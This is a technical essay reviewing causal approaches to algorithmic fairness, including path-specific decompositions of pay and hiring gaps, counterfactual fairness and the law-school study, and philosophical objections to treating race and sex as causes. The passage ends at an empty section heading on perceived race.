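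The bank can't find the coefficient of 2 by fitting a line that predicts savings from postcode, because A affects both. If A is 0 or 1 with equal chance and W = A + noise with a variance of 0.25, the fitted slope will be 2.5. A model that used S − 2.5W would penalise people for living in richer postcodes. Removing the effects that the sceptic objects to is harder still. Unless the model has A as an input, it can't in general remove them without also removing effects that pass through resolving variables.

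We could easily tell the two invented admissions processes apart once we knew which departments people applied to. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that more records are not always enough to distinguish one causal process from another. Their proof uses two causal graphs, from earlier work by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro, that can produce identical data on the protected attribute, features, outcomes and predictions. When the same variable is labelled as resolving in both graphs, the most accurate predictor is acceptable to the sceptic under only one of them.

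### Plečko and Bareinboim's framework

*Causal Fairness Analysis* tries to turn these ideas into a standard procedure. The analyst sorts the variables into four groups: the protected attribute, confounders that it doesn't affect, mediators that it may affect, and the outcome. The analyst doesn't need to draw the arrows among the confounders or among the mediators, because those arrows don't change the main measures. But the basic version still assumes, for example, that no hidden variable affects both the mediators and the outcome.

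Plečko and Bareinboim write x₀ and x₁ for the two values of the protected attribute and call the raw gap the total variation, TV. In slightly shortened notation, one of their decompositions is:

TV(x₀, x₁) = DE(x₀, x₁ | x₀) − IE(x₁, x₀ | x₀) − SE(x₁, x₀)

DE, IE and SE are the direct, indirect and spurious effects. The order of x₀ and x₁ in the brackets gives the direction of the change, and "| x₀" means the average is over members of the group x₀. The formula subtracts the indirect and spurious effects because they are measured in the opposite direction from the gap. In the hiring example, the direct effect is 2, the indirect effect is −3 and the spurious effect is −2, so the formula gives 2 − (−3) − (−2) = 7.

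As the Berkeley figures showed, the direct effect can depend on the starting group. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore suggest calculating the direct and indirect effects in both directions and averaging the results. They apply this to data on US government employees from 2018, in which men earned $14,000 a year more than women on average. The confounders are age, race and nationality, and the mediators are family status, education and information about the job. A 2023 version of the work by Plečko and Bareinboim gives these estimates, with 95% confidence intervals:

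| Part of the pay gap | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | $9,980 ± $1,049 |
| Indirect | $5,126 ± $778 |
| Spurious | −$1,675 ± $955 |

Adding the three estimates gives $13,431, which is close to the $14,000 gap. The printed formula instead subtracts the spurious effect, which would give $16,781. The sign of the spurious estimate is probably reversed, in which case differences in age, race and nationality slightly reduce the pay gap.

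Plečko and Bareinboim treat the direct effect as evidence of disparate treatment, the American legal term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute. That is a strong conclusion to draw from these data, because the $9,980 includes any effect of sex through mediators that the analyst didn't have. In the hiring example, the direct effect likewise grew when the employer kept no record of community service.

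The opposite mistake is also possible, because effects can cancel out. In another of their examples, a company is 20 points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. If half of the applicants are young, the natural direct effect is zero. Averaging over the women alone gives a direct effect of less than 4 points, since slightly more of them are young. The analyst sees the full 20 points only by looking at each age group separately.

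Effects along different paths can also cancel. Suppose women do their jobs better than men and earn one extra unit of pay for it, but a biased manager gives every man one extra unit. Average pay is then equal, and an audit of the raw gap would miss the bias.

Forcing a model to have no gap can create this kind of cancellation. In the hiring example, the most accurate linear predictor with no gap between the groups is

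Ŷ = −5A + 3M + 4Z

apart from a constant. It has a direct effect of −5, which offsets the indirect effect of 3 and the non-causal 2. The employer would have replaced a direct advantage for conservatives with a larger direct penalty. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that this is typical: in a linear model with randomly chosen coefficients, the most accurate predictor with no gap will almost never have direct, indirect and spurious effects that are all zero. They also tried three standard methods for reducing gaps on data about defendants scored by COMPAS, the risk tool used in bail decisions. All three substantially reduced the racial gap, but did not necessarily remove the separate effects.

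### Does the non-causal part count?

Binkyte and colleagues say that the part of a gap due to a confounder "should not count as discrimination". In the hiring example, richer candidates score higher because of their training and are also more conservative. The employer would give them 4 points per unit of Z whatever their beliefs, so their beliefs do not cause this part of the gap.

Plečko and Bareinboim include the spurious effect under disparate impact, the legal doctrine that covers apparently neutral practices with much worse results for a protected group. In their procedure, the analyst first decides which variables to excuse because the organisation has a legitimate need to use them (called "business necessity" in law). These can include confounders, such as age, race and nationality in the pay example. If the analyst doesn't excuse the confounders, a statistically significant spurious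 effect is evidence of disparate impact.

The choice can make a large difference. In *CausalFairnessInAction*, a 2025 paper on a software package for this kind of analysis, Mahajan trained a model on the COMPAS data that was 32.6 points more likely to label Black people than White people as high-risk. Of this gap, 15.4 points were direct, 7.1 went through mediators such as prior offences, and 10.1 were due to confounding by age and gender. Mahajan counts the 10.1 points towards disparate impact, while Binkyte and colleagues would leave them out. The package can also divide up differences in error rates, using a method based on earlier work that does not treat the spurious part as discriminatory.

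Part of this disagreement is about the word "discrimination". If it means an effect of the protected attribute, the non-causal part is excluded by definition, though it may still be unfair. Whether a gap counts as discrimination can then depend on a debatable detail of the graph. Binkyte and colleagues object to hiring by address because they treat address as a mediator and a proxy. Plečko and Bareinboim give postcode as an example of a confounder, since history can link race to location without either clearly causing the other. If non-causal parts never counted, a lender could excuse redlining just by classifying postcode as a confounder instead of a mediator.

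It seems better to ask the same thing about confounders as about mediators: does the decision-maker have a good reason to use this variable? An employer might have one for rewarding better training, but not for rewarding the name of an expensive school. People who agree on every number in the hiring example could still disagree about how much of the gap is unfair:

| What counts as unfair | Points out of 7 |
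|---|---|
| Only the direct effect | 2 |
| The direct effect and the path through address | 3 |
| Those two and the non-causal part | 5 |
| The whole gap | 7 |

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* doesn't claim to settle this. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), which summarises it, says that labelling variables as proxies or resolving involves making "deliberate judgment calls". Even choice of department, the standard example of a resolving variable, might not deserve the label. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest that society, rather than the university, may be to blame for discouraging women from applying to some departments. But if the university had given a department fewer places because most of its applicants were women, few people would accept choice of department as an excuse for the gap, even though the admissions table could be the same.

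## Counterfactual fairness

A developer can try to build a predictor in which the protected attribute has no effect on any individual's prediction, rather than dividing up a gap after the fact. Kusner and colleagues turned this idea into a definition in 2017, and most later work on causal fairness either uses or criticizes it.

The definition needs a structural causal model of the features. In the notation of Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, a later paper by the same four researchers, a predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

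P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for all values of y, x, a and a′.

The vertical bar means "given that", so both sides of the equation are about people with features x and protected attribute a. Ŷ(a, U) is the prediction for such a person if we set their attribute to a, the value it already has. Ŷ(a′, U) is the prediction if we set it to a′ and recompute everything that depends on it. U stands for the person's background factors, which we may know only as a range of possibilities with a probability for each. The equation means that, among people with features x and attribute a, the probability of predicting y would be the same if their attribute had been a′.

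Counterfactual fairness compares a person with the same person in a world where their protected attribute, such as race, is different, rather than with another person who has the same features. A fair predictor may therefore treat two people with the same features differently. For example, if both race and aggression affect how red a car a driver chooses, two drivers of different races with equally red cars differ in aggression, so an insurer's fair predictor gives them different risks.

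A weaker rule would require only that the average prediction stay the same if everyone's attribute changed. Loftus and colleagues show that every decision could then reverse, as long as half the reversals went in each direction.

Plečko and Bareinboim object that the 2017 definition isn't fully individual either, because it compares probabilities rather than the two predictions themselves. Silva (2024), one of the definition's four inventors, defends it in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Comparing probabilities and comparing predictions give different results only if the predictor contains extra randomness that differs between the actual and counterfactual worlds, such as a separate coin toss in each, and Silva considers such predictors useless in practice.

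### Predictors that satisfy the definition

The easiest way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that the protected attribute A doesn't affect. Kusner and colleagues prove that if W is a set of such variables, so that no chain of arrows leads from A to any of them, then any prediction g(W) satisfies the definition.

1. Take a person with X = x and A = a, and infer their background factors. Both sides of the definition use the same facts about the person, so both have the same probabilities for U.
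2. Pick any possible value of U. Setting A to a′ replaces the equation for A and leaves every other equation alone.
3. The equations that determine W don't contain A, or anything that depends on A, since otherwise a chain of arrows would lead from A to W. So W keeps its value.
4. Therefore g(W) keeps its value too. This holds for every possible U, so the probabilities on the two sides are equal.

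The proof also implies that a model could use the race of a person's mother and still satisfy the definition, because a person's race doesn't affect their mother's race. Kusner and colleagues respond that the list of protected attributes would then be at fault and should include the mother's race. Silva adds that the definition doesn't settle what belongs on the list, because that is a value judgement.

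A predictor can also be counterfactually fair while using variables that A affects, provided the effects cancel. The red-car insurer's predictor that includes race, X − A, passes because it always equals aggression, U. Kusner and colleagues point out that any predictor based on car colour, X, alone will fail in this model unless it is constant, because changing A always changes X.

Adding the protected attribute to the model doesn't help if the attribute also affects the target, as it did in the city where recorded arrests were U + 0.5A. A perfect prediction of those arrests changes with A, so it isn't counterfactually fair.

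Cancellation can also hide a bias. In an earlier example, women did their jobs better than men, but a biased manager gave every man an extra unit of pay. If A is 1 for men and 0 for women, performance is U − A and pay is (U − A) + A = U. Pay passes the test by the same arithmetic as the fair insurance predictor, but it is still biased because better work is a good reason for better pay. A group's taste for red cars, by contrast, has nothing to do with accidents.

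Plečko and Bareinboim use this example against counterfactual fairness. Silva replies that the definition is for building predictors, not for judging an existing outcome such as pay, and that anyone who wants differences in performance to count can use a path-specific version. That reply is fair for a developer, but an auditor who applied the basic definition to the company's pay would still miss the manager's bias.

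### Three levels of assumption

A protected attribute such as race may affect almost everything a lender or college records, which leaves few variables for W. Kusner and colleagues therefore describe three levels at which a developer can work. Each level requires more assumptions than the one before and lets the developer extract more information from the data.

- **Level 1** uses only recorded features that the protected attribute doesn't affect. The developer needs to know which features those are, but nothing else about the causal structure.
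- **Level 2** assumes that some unrecorded variable, such as a student's knowledge, partly determines the recorded features. The model gives a range of likely values for it.
- **Level 3** assumes equations that determine each feature exactly, usually as a part that depends on the protected attribute plus a personal remainder. The developer subtracts the first part and predicts from the remainder.

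As an example of Level 3, suppose the average test score is 60 in one group and 70 in the other, and group membership causes the whole difference. Subtracting the group average turns a score of 66 into +6 for a member of the first group and −4 for a member of the second.

Level 2 training has to account for uncertainty about the unrecorded variable, U. For each person in the training data, the computer draws many possible values of U from the causal model, given that person's features and protected attribute, and replaces the person's record with one copy for each draw. A standard learning algorithm then looks for the function of U and any Level 1 features that best predicts the recorded target. To make a prediction for someone new, the computer again draws values of U and averages the function's outputs.

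The recorded target may be biased, as it was in the bank whose clerks based charges on race. The procedure still trains the predictor on that target, but uses only information that the protected attribute didn't influence to predict it.

### The law-school study

Kusner and colleagues tested this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's average first-year grade from their earlier grades, entrance exam score, race and sex. The researchers thought that race and sex affected all the grades and scores, which left no variables for Level 1 to use.

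The Level 2 model has an unrecorded variable called knowledge, which affects earlier grades, the exam score and first-year grades. Race and sex also affect all three, but not knowledge. The Level 3 model predicts earlier grades and exam scores from race and sex, then uses the differences between the actual and predicted values to predict first-year grades.

They measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error, so lower is better:

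| Predictor | RMSE |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Without race and sex | 0.894 |
| Level 2 (knowledge) | 0.929 |
| Level 3 (remainders) | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors were about 5% and 6% larger than those of the predictor that used all the variables. If the causal models are right, counterfactual fairness required a modest loss of accuracy.

But the study couldn't check whether they are. To test whether the two ordinary predictors were fair, the researchers assumed that their Level 2 model was true, used it to generate versions of the students with a different race or sex, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted the predictions of the model that used all features, and had a smaller effect on those of the model that left out race and sex. Changing sex made little difference to either, because sex was only weakly linked to grades and exam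 scores in the fitted Level 2 model.

Kusner and colleagues defend this as normal practice, since researchers usually test causal methods on simulated data where the assumptions hold, and check the assumptions separately. This is a reasonable way to show that the method works as intended, but it gives a law school no reason to think that the Level 2 predictor is fair to real applicants. For instance, the model assumes that race has no effect on knowledge, which would be false if some groups went to worse schools. Álvarez (2026) notes in *Implementing Causal Perception* that two people with different causal models can disagree about how far the same criterion is violated.

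### A perfect prediction that fails

A completely accurate prediction can still violate counterfactual fairness, and this is the definition's most disputed feature. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a bank that wants to predict who will default on a loan. Prejudiced employers turn away qualified applicants from one group, and people without jobs are more likely to default.

Suppose two groups are the same size and 60% of each are qualified. Unqualified people never find work, 30% of employers refuse to hire members of group 1, and people default if and only if they have no job. Then 40% of group 0 will default, compared with 58% of group 1. The extra 18% of group 1 are qualified people who met a prejudiced employer.

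A bank that could predict every default would refuse exactly those applicants who were going to default. But if the 18% had been in group 0, they would have had jobs and would have repaid. The bank would then have made a different prediction for them, so the perfect predictor is counterfactually unfair.

If the bank can see qualifications, it could use those instead, because group membership doesn't affect them in this model. The best prediction based on qualifications gives a qualified applicant a 15% risk of default, whichever group they belong to. The true risk for qualified applicants is 0% in group 0 and 30% in group 1.

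Kusner and colleagues see this as a merit. The records reflect a world in which people are punished for something outside their control, and a bank that copies the records will punish them again. Kusner and colleagues also think it resolves a well-known conflict between two fairness aims. Many people want those who would repay to have the same chance of a loan in each group, and approved borrowers to repay at the same rate in each group. If default rates differ between groups, an imperfect predictor generally can't achieve both. Kusner and colleagues think neither aim is right when the protected attribute causes the difference in defaults, because both measure the predictor against a biased outcome.

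The objection is that the 30% risk is real. If the bank lends to 100 qualified members of group 1, about 30 will default, and they may be worse off than if the bank had refused them. The bank would also be underestimating one group's risk and overestimating the other's, which was the complaint against the red-car insurer.

Silva takes this objection seriously and asks whether the loan would help such an applicant. One answer is to use the ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases and the fair prediction to rank everyone else. Another is to change who bears the loss when an applicant fails. Governments or charities could cover part of the loss on these loans, and a university could make it easy for a struggling student to move to a more suitable course. Silva argues that refusing the loan looks kind only because the borrower bears most of the loss if they default.

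This seems right, but it means the case for counterfactual fairness depends on someone agreeing to bear that cost. Otherwise, the bank would pass an employer's injustice on to its shareholders and the 30 borrowers. The red-car insurer didn't face this dilemma because its fair prediction was also the accurate one.

### Is everyone worse off?

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, describe a more general drawback. They consider a college with a limited number of places and a range of people who might run its admissions. All of these people want students who will graduate, and they may also want more students from an underrepresented group, but they differ in how much weight they give to diversity. The paper argues that for almost any population of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness has an alternative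 with the same number of places that all of these people would prefer. Economists call the counterfactually fair policy strongly Pareto dominated in this case.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within each group, and on which applicants are worth admitting if there is room. They can disagree only about how to compare applicants from different groups.
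- The value of admitting an applicant varies smoothly across the population, without large clusters of applicants who have exactly the same value. The same must be true of the values that applicants would have had in each group, taken together.
- "Almost any" has a technical meaning. Exceptions exist, but they are as rare as picking a number at random between 0 and 1 and getting exactly 0.5.

Under the first assumption, the policies that aren't dominated set a cutoff for each group and admit everyone above it. Counterfactual fairness usually rules these policies out.

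Counterfactual fairness rules out nearly every policy in one common setting. Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 college applicants whose race affected their educational opportunities, which in turn affected their preparation and test scores. The college could see only race and test score. The only counterfactually fair policy was a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance of admission.

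To see why, suppose the applicants with the best chance of admission are members of group 0 with a certain score, and their chance is 80%. If they had been in group 1, they might have had any score, some more likely than others. Fairness requires their average chance across those possible scores to be 80% as well. Nobody has a chance above 80%, so the average can be 80% only if every member of group 1 has an 80% chance. Each member of group 0 must have the same chance as they would have had in group 1, so they all have an 80% chance too. Since all applicants must have the same chance, a college with places for only a tenth of them must give each a 10% chance.

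If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people by age and be fair by this definition, but it still couldn't use their test scores.

The argument fails if race changes everybody's score by the same amount. If being in group 1 lowers every applicant's score by exactly 50 points, a college can set group 1's cutoff 50 points lower, and nobody's result would change with their race. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention this exception but think the real effects of race vary a lot between people. The exception matters because the Level 3 model in the law-school study makes this assumption. The general theorem doesn't cover that model either, since with a fixed shift, either of an applicant's two possible scores determines the other.

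Silva answers objections of this kind by separating predictions from decisions. Counterfactual fairness limits the information a prediction can use, and a college can then combine the prediction with other aims, such as a minimum intake of students from some background. Silva says that anyone who expects the definition by itself to guarantee a Pareto-optimal allocation has "seriously misunderstood it". Silva admits that the 2017 paper sometimes used "prediction" and "decision" interchangeably, which invited the confusion.

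This reply may well make the final decision counterfactually unfair, because an applicant's result can depend on their group if the college sets a target for the protected group itself. A better defence may be to question the theorem's definition of a worse policy, which assumes that decision-makers care only about graduates and diversity. The theorem doesn't apply to someone who thinks it wrong in itself for the effects of race to decide who gets a place. They would still have to explain to the underrepresented group why a lottery is better than a policy that admits more of its members and produces more graduates.

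### Is it just demographic parity?

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. It uses no causal model, and people often criticise it as crude. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a university that admits equal proportions of men and women but chooses only women who faced few barriers.

 The policy passes, as this 2026 paper points out, because demographic parity looks only at group totals.

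Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness is much the same as demographic parity. One half of the argument is fairly uncontroversial. If the prediction depends only on background factors, and these have the same distribution in each group, then so does the prediction. For example, the red-car predictor X − A equals aggression, which averages 0 in both groups.

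Even this half assumes that nothing confounds the protected attribute. In the hiring example with a gap of seven points, socio-economic status affects both political beliefs and the score. A predictor based only on status would be counterfactually fair, because beliefs don't affect status, but conservatives would still score two points higher on average. Loftus and colleagues accept this result and say that anyone who finds it unfair should treat status as another protected attribute.

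Without confounding, demographic parity can serve as a test of counterfactual fairness. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in a model of the Berkeley case without confounders. The gap between men's and women's admission rates would therefore show that admissions were counterfactually unfair, even if each department treated the sexes equally. An analyst who wants to treat the effect of department choice as fair needs a path-specific version of the definition.

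The other half of Rosenblatt and Witter's argument is that a predictor satisfying demographic parity is also counterfactually fair. They take any such predictor and define the background factor U as its output. The output has the same distribution in every group, as U should, and a predictor that outputs U is counterfactually fair.

Silva objects that calling a number U doesn't make it a real background factor. The counterexample is a predictor that measures how many standard deviations a person's score is above their own group's average. If scores are normally distributed in each group, this predictor satisfies demographic parity. For someone in group 0 who is one standard deviation above average, the score they would have had in group 1 depends on the correlation between the scores that people would have in the two groups. If the correlation is 1, they would also have been one standard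 deviation above average in group 1, and the prediction wouldn't change. If it is 0.5, people like them would have averaged only half a standard deviation above group 1's mean, with a wide spread. Nobody has both scores, so the correlation cannot be estimated from any data.

Rosenblatt and Witter agree with Silva that a predictor with demographic parity can fail counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed. Their theorem applies when the developer can choose the causal model after building the predictor. But if a developer can always choose a model in which the predictor is fair, a critic can usually choose one in which it is unfair. Silva's argument is stronger, because a causal model is supposed to be a claim about how the world works.

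Rosenblatt and Witter repeated the law-school study and added two simple methods. Both take a student's rank within their own group and assign the grade at that rank in the whole population. These methods had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for Level 2 and 0.908 for Level 3. The simple methods and Level 2 passed a test for demographic parity. Level 3 failed badly; the probability that chance alone would produce such large differences between groups was about 6 in 10¹⁵.

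Silva replies that results like this mean little if the causal model is wrong. But under the Level 3 model, the remainders are unrelated to race and sex, and in the same test they were related. So the result is evidence against the more accurate of the two fair models, and against the assumption that race shifts every student's score by the same amount. That assumption had also offered a way to avoid the lottery.

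The simple methods also keep students in the same order within each group, while the three levels changed the order in a sample of 40 Black men. Rosenblatt and Witter see this as a drawback of the levels, because people will trust a system more if better performance within a group always leads to a better prediction. Silva finds the change unsurprising and sees no reason to preserve the order that an unfair predictor produced.

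### When a group measure is enough

Anthis and Veitch take a middle position, in which the causal structure determines which group measure, if any, matches counterfactual fairness. They identify three cases:

| How the bias arises | Example | Matching group measure |
|---|---|---|
| The protected attribute distorts the recorded target | Race affects whether the authorities prosecute a crime, but not who commits one | Demographic parity |
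| The attribute and the target both affect who is in the data | Richer people and people with a disease are more likely to have laboratory tests | Equalised odds: among people with the same outcome, predictions don't depend on group |
| The attribute and the features both affect who is in the data | A bank has records only for people who chose to be its customers | Calibration: among people with the same prediction, outcomes don't depend on group |

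In the laboratory and bank cases, the best counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate of all predictors for a population without the selection. In the laboratory case, this also requires the disease to be equally common in both populations. Under these conditions, requiring counterfactual fairness reduces accuracy only on the biased data.

These results assume that the correlation between the protected attribute and the target is purely spurious, which excludes the loan-default case. They also assume that causal effects don't cancel exactly. That is plausible for effects that arise naturally, but a developer who forces a model to satisfy a group measure can create a cancellation. The employer whose model offset one advantage for conservatives with a penalty did this. So a group measure seems safer as a check on a predictor than as a training target.

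In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (May 2026), Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues consider students whose coursework depends on ability, gender and luck. They prove that counterfactual fairness in this model is equivalent to demographic parity among students of the same ability. This is stricter than parity among all students, which wouldn't be enough for counterfactual fairness, so the result is compatible with Silva's argument.

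The proof assumes that ability is unrelated to gender and that a known formula recovers ability from coursework and gender. It also draws luck afresh when imagining the student with another gender. If a noisy neighbour spoiled the student's homework, the imagined student may or may not have been disturbed. This avoids Silva's unknowable correlation, but it slightly changes the question from what would have happened to this student to what tends to happen to students of the same ability.

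The method corrects an existing model without retraining it. For example, a girl's predicted grade might be higher than those of 80% of girls with her ability. If the grade at that rank is 14 for girls and 16 for boys, and there are equally many girls and boys, the method gives 15 to both her and a boy at the same rank. The guaranteed limit on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of students, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

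### Switching the attribute without a causal model

Much of the recent work on lending avoids causal models. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) cites a review of 414 articles from 2013 to 2024, none of which had applied counterfactual fairness to real credit data, because the causal graph was too hard to specify. Rosenblatt and Witter made one attempt, with a graph they drew by hand for a public set of loan records. *Decomposing Discrimination* itself uses a causal model to separate the effects on credit decisions, and *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) uses one to study how much effort applicants need to make.

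*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) runs a model twice for each person, once with each value of the protected attribute and all other features unchanged, and averages the two predictions. On three standard datasets, including German credit records, this reduced the gap between groups' rates of favourable predictions by up to 38%, and accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original model's.

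In a linear model, averaging amounts to replacing the protected attribute with a constant. It therefore works for the bank whose clerks charged by race but makes the red-car insurer's fair predictor unfair. The remedy that Grabowicz and colleagues proposed has the same results in both cases.

Switching only the protected attribute tests whether a model uses that attribute directly. This matches counterfactual fairness only if the attribute affects none of the other features that the model uses. In the insurer's case, the test gives the wrong result for both predictors. The predictor without race passes because race isn't one of its inputs, and the fair predictor fails.

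*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) also doesn't use a causal graph. It matches each credit applicant with a similar person from the other group and checks whether the model's explanations for the two are consistent. Because this compares different people, the results depend on which similarities are used to match them. For example, pairing drivers because they both have red cars would produce bad matches.

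Other methods are for transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. Developers now also use transformers on tables of data. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) swaps the protected category during training and penalises changes in how strongly the network connects that category to other features. According to Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, the developers of this method acknowledge that it gives no formal causal guarantee. Another system, FairPFN, learns from artificial datasets generated by many structural causal models, so its users don't have to supply a causal model.

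Anderson and colleagues compare two ways of imagining a person with a different protected attribute. The first changes only the attribute, while the second uses a language model to also change any features in the person's record that the attribute would plausibly have affected. They then find the layers of the network through which the attribute influences the prediction, and adjust the activity there to reduce that influence. The rewritten records are closer to what the definition requires, but they rely on causal assumptions that the language model learned from its training text. The researchers check the records against a causal graph that an algorithm estimates from the data, but this graph may also be wrong.

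Methods with an explicit causal model at least let readers see which causal relationships are assumed. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) uses such models to count how many decisions would change from favourable to unfavourable, and how many would do the reverse, if the protected attribute changed. It also accounts for uncertainty about the causal graph.

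## Whether the required causal model can be had

Every causal measure of fairness depends on the answer to a question such as "What would this applicant's record look like if she had been white?" Some critics doubt that the question makes sense. Others think it does but doubt that anyone could answer it.

### Whether race and sex can be causes

The older, practical objection is that an experimenter can assign patients to a drug, but, as Binkyte and colleagues point out, nobody can change a person's race to see what happens to their income. The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland summed up this objection in the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Holland argued in 1986 that an attribute can't be a cause in an experiment, because anyone whose attribute changed would no longer be the same person.

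Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour defended the opposite view in a 2014 commentary called *Race and Sex Are Causes*. They and other writers, including Pearl, see no reason in principle to deny that something is a cause just because we can't manipulate it. For example, nobody can change the phase of the moon, yet it affects the tides. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, an article on causes we can't manipulate, criticizes the slogan for becoming a dogma.

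The dispute seems less important among epidemiologists. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* calls it "something of a storm in a teacup". The paper argues that it would be very strange to deny that race can be a cause of disease, but that we need more care before claiming that a group of white people would have had a 20% lower risk if they had been Afro-Caribbean. Fairness measures need this more demanding kind of claim because they have to work out a specific prediction for an individual.

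### When the effects are part of the category

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, argues that the debate about manipulation misses the real problem. She criticises the idea that we detect discrimination by comparing what happens to two people who are identical except that one is Black and the other white. This requires that we can change a person's race while leaving the rest of the person alone. She thinks we can do that only with the outward signs of race, such as skin colour or a name.

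Kohler-Hausmann, a constructivist about race, holds that racial categories come from centuries of social practice, including slavery, colonisation and segregation, rather than from biology. On this view, a person's race is largely their position in those social arrangements, so we can't change the race while holding the position fixed. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) applies this criticism to the question, in Pearl's book *Causality*, of whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else the same.

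Causal graphs rely on modularity, the assumption that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that we can alter without changing the others. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that modularity fails when a supposed effect of a social category such as sex helps to make the category what it is.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is religion. Suppose a graph has arrows from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" and to "believes in the resurrection". If the graph is modular, we could send every Catholic to a Saturday service at a Jewish temple instead without changing what being Catholic means or its other effects. That is hard to believe, because Sunday Mass is part of what Catholicism is. They call this a constitutive relation and compare it to the relation between water and its atoms. Hydrogen doesn't cause a water molecule in the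 way a thrown rock causes a window to break, and removing one hydrogen atom to see what difference it makes leaves a hydroxide ion, which isn't water.

They accept that many individual Catholics skip Mass and that an employer could meet one. Their claim is about the category as society understands it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex in the Berkeley admissions case, where the standard graph has an arrow from sex to choice of department. More men than women apply to study mathematics, and people associate mathematics with men. They argue that these facts are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. An analyst who asks how the university would have treated women if they had applied to mathematics as often as men is therefore imagining a society in which sex means something else. The answer may not show whether admissions were fair in ours.

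Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also use an example to explain why discrimination is wrong. An admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This may be irrational and unkind, but it doesn't seem wrong in the way that rejecting women is. They explain the difference by noting that society doesn't treat people differently for having attached earlobes. If teachers steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, and everyone came to think of them as unsuited to it, then rejecting them would be discrimination in the full sense. So the direct effect of sex on admission is objectionable because of the indirect effects, which the causal analyst tries to set aside. They want researchers to diagram what makes up a category before debating which ways of acting on it are fair.

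The earlobe example is convincing about why sex discrimination is especially serious, but it doesn't show that a person's sex has no effects. Social convention makes a banknote money, but swapping the banknote in someone's wallet for blank paper would change what they can buy, even with the convention still in place. Similarly, we can ask how one applicant would have fared as a man, with society's ideas about men unchanged.

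The objection is much stronger against analyses that change a whole group at once, for example by giving all of Berkeley's women the men's choices of department, or that split the effect of sex into separate paths. Counterfactual fairness in its basic form avoids the splitting because it changes everything that depends on the attribute together, but the developer still has to know what depends on the attribute.

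Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race would make sense of the counterfactual. Sceptics about race say that there are no races, which leaves nothing to change. Constructivists keep the concept to fight injustice, and Kasirzadeh and Smart think this arguably makes it unsuitable for counterfactual changes made for any other purpose. They reject the remaining theory, that race is a biological attribute, as scientifically outdated.

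The step about constructivism is the weakest, since many people who test algorithms for unfairness would say they are fighting injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart also say counterfactual fairness assumes that everything about a person except their race stays the same, when the definition keeps fixed only what race doesn't affect. But they also ask how a developer could know what race doesn't affect, and that question is harder to answer. They want developers to state openly what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, what is lost when race becomes a variable, and whether their choice could harm efforts against racial injustice.

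### What "if Nora had not been Latina" could mean

Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for a combination of more specific interventions. Each may be possible, even if nobody could carry them all out together. They think it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex are causes, because the claim that an outcome is unfair depends on a plausible causal chain from race to that outcome.

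This makes the idea coherent, but the shorthand can mean several things. Holland had raised the same difficulty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of the Manipulability Theory in Clarifying Causal Claims* discusses it for the claim that being female causes discrimination in hiring.

Kasirzadeh and Smart have an example in which a lender turns down Nora, a Latina woman who earns $40,000, and would have approved her if she had earned $60,000. They ask how anyone could judge the claim that she would have got the loan if she had not been Latina. Suppose that the lender looks only at income, and that the other incomes below are right (they are invented):

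| What we imagine changing | Nora's income | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The name and ethnicity on her application | $40,000 | Refused |
| How employers have seen her throughout her career | $52,000 | Refused |
| The family and neighbourhood she was born into | $63,000 | Approved |

The claim is true only if we imagine the change in the last row. The changes in the other two rows are coherent, but a developer who draws a point labelled "race" and intervenes on it has to pick one of the three, and may not notice doing so. Holland's worry also applies again to the last row, since it isn't obvious that someone born to different parents would be Nora.

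### Perceived race and swapped names

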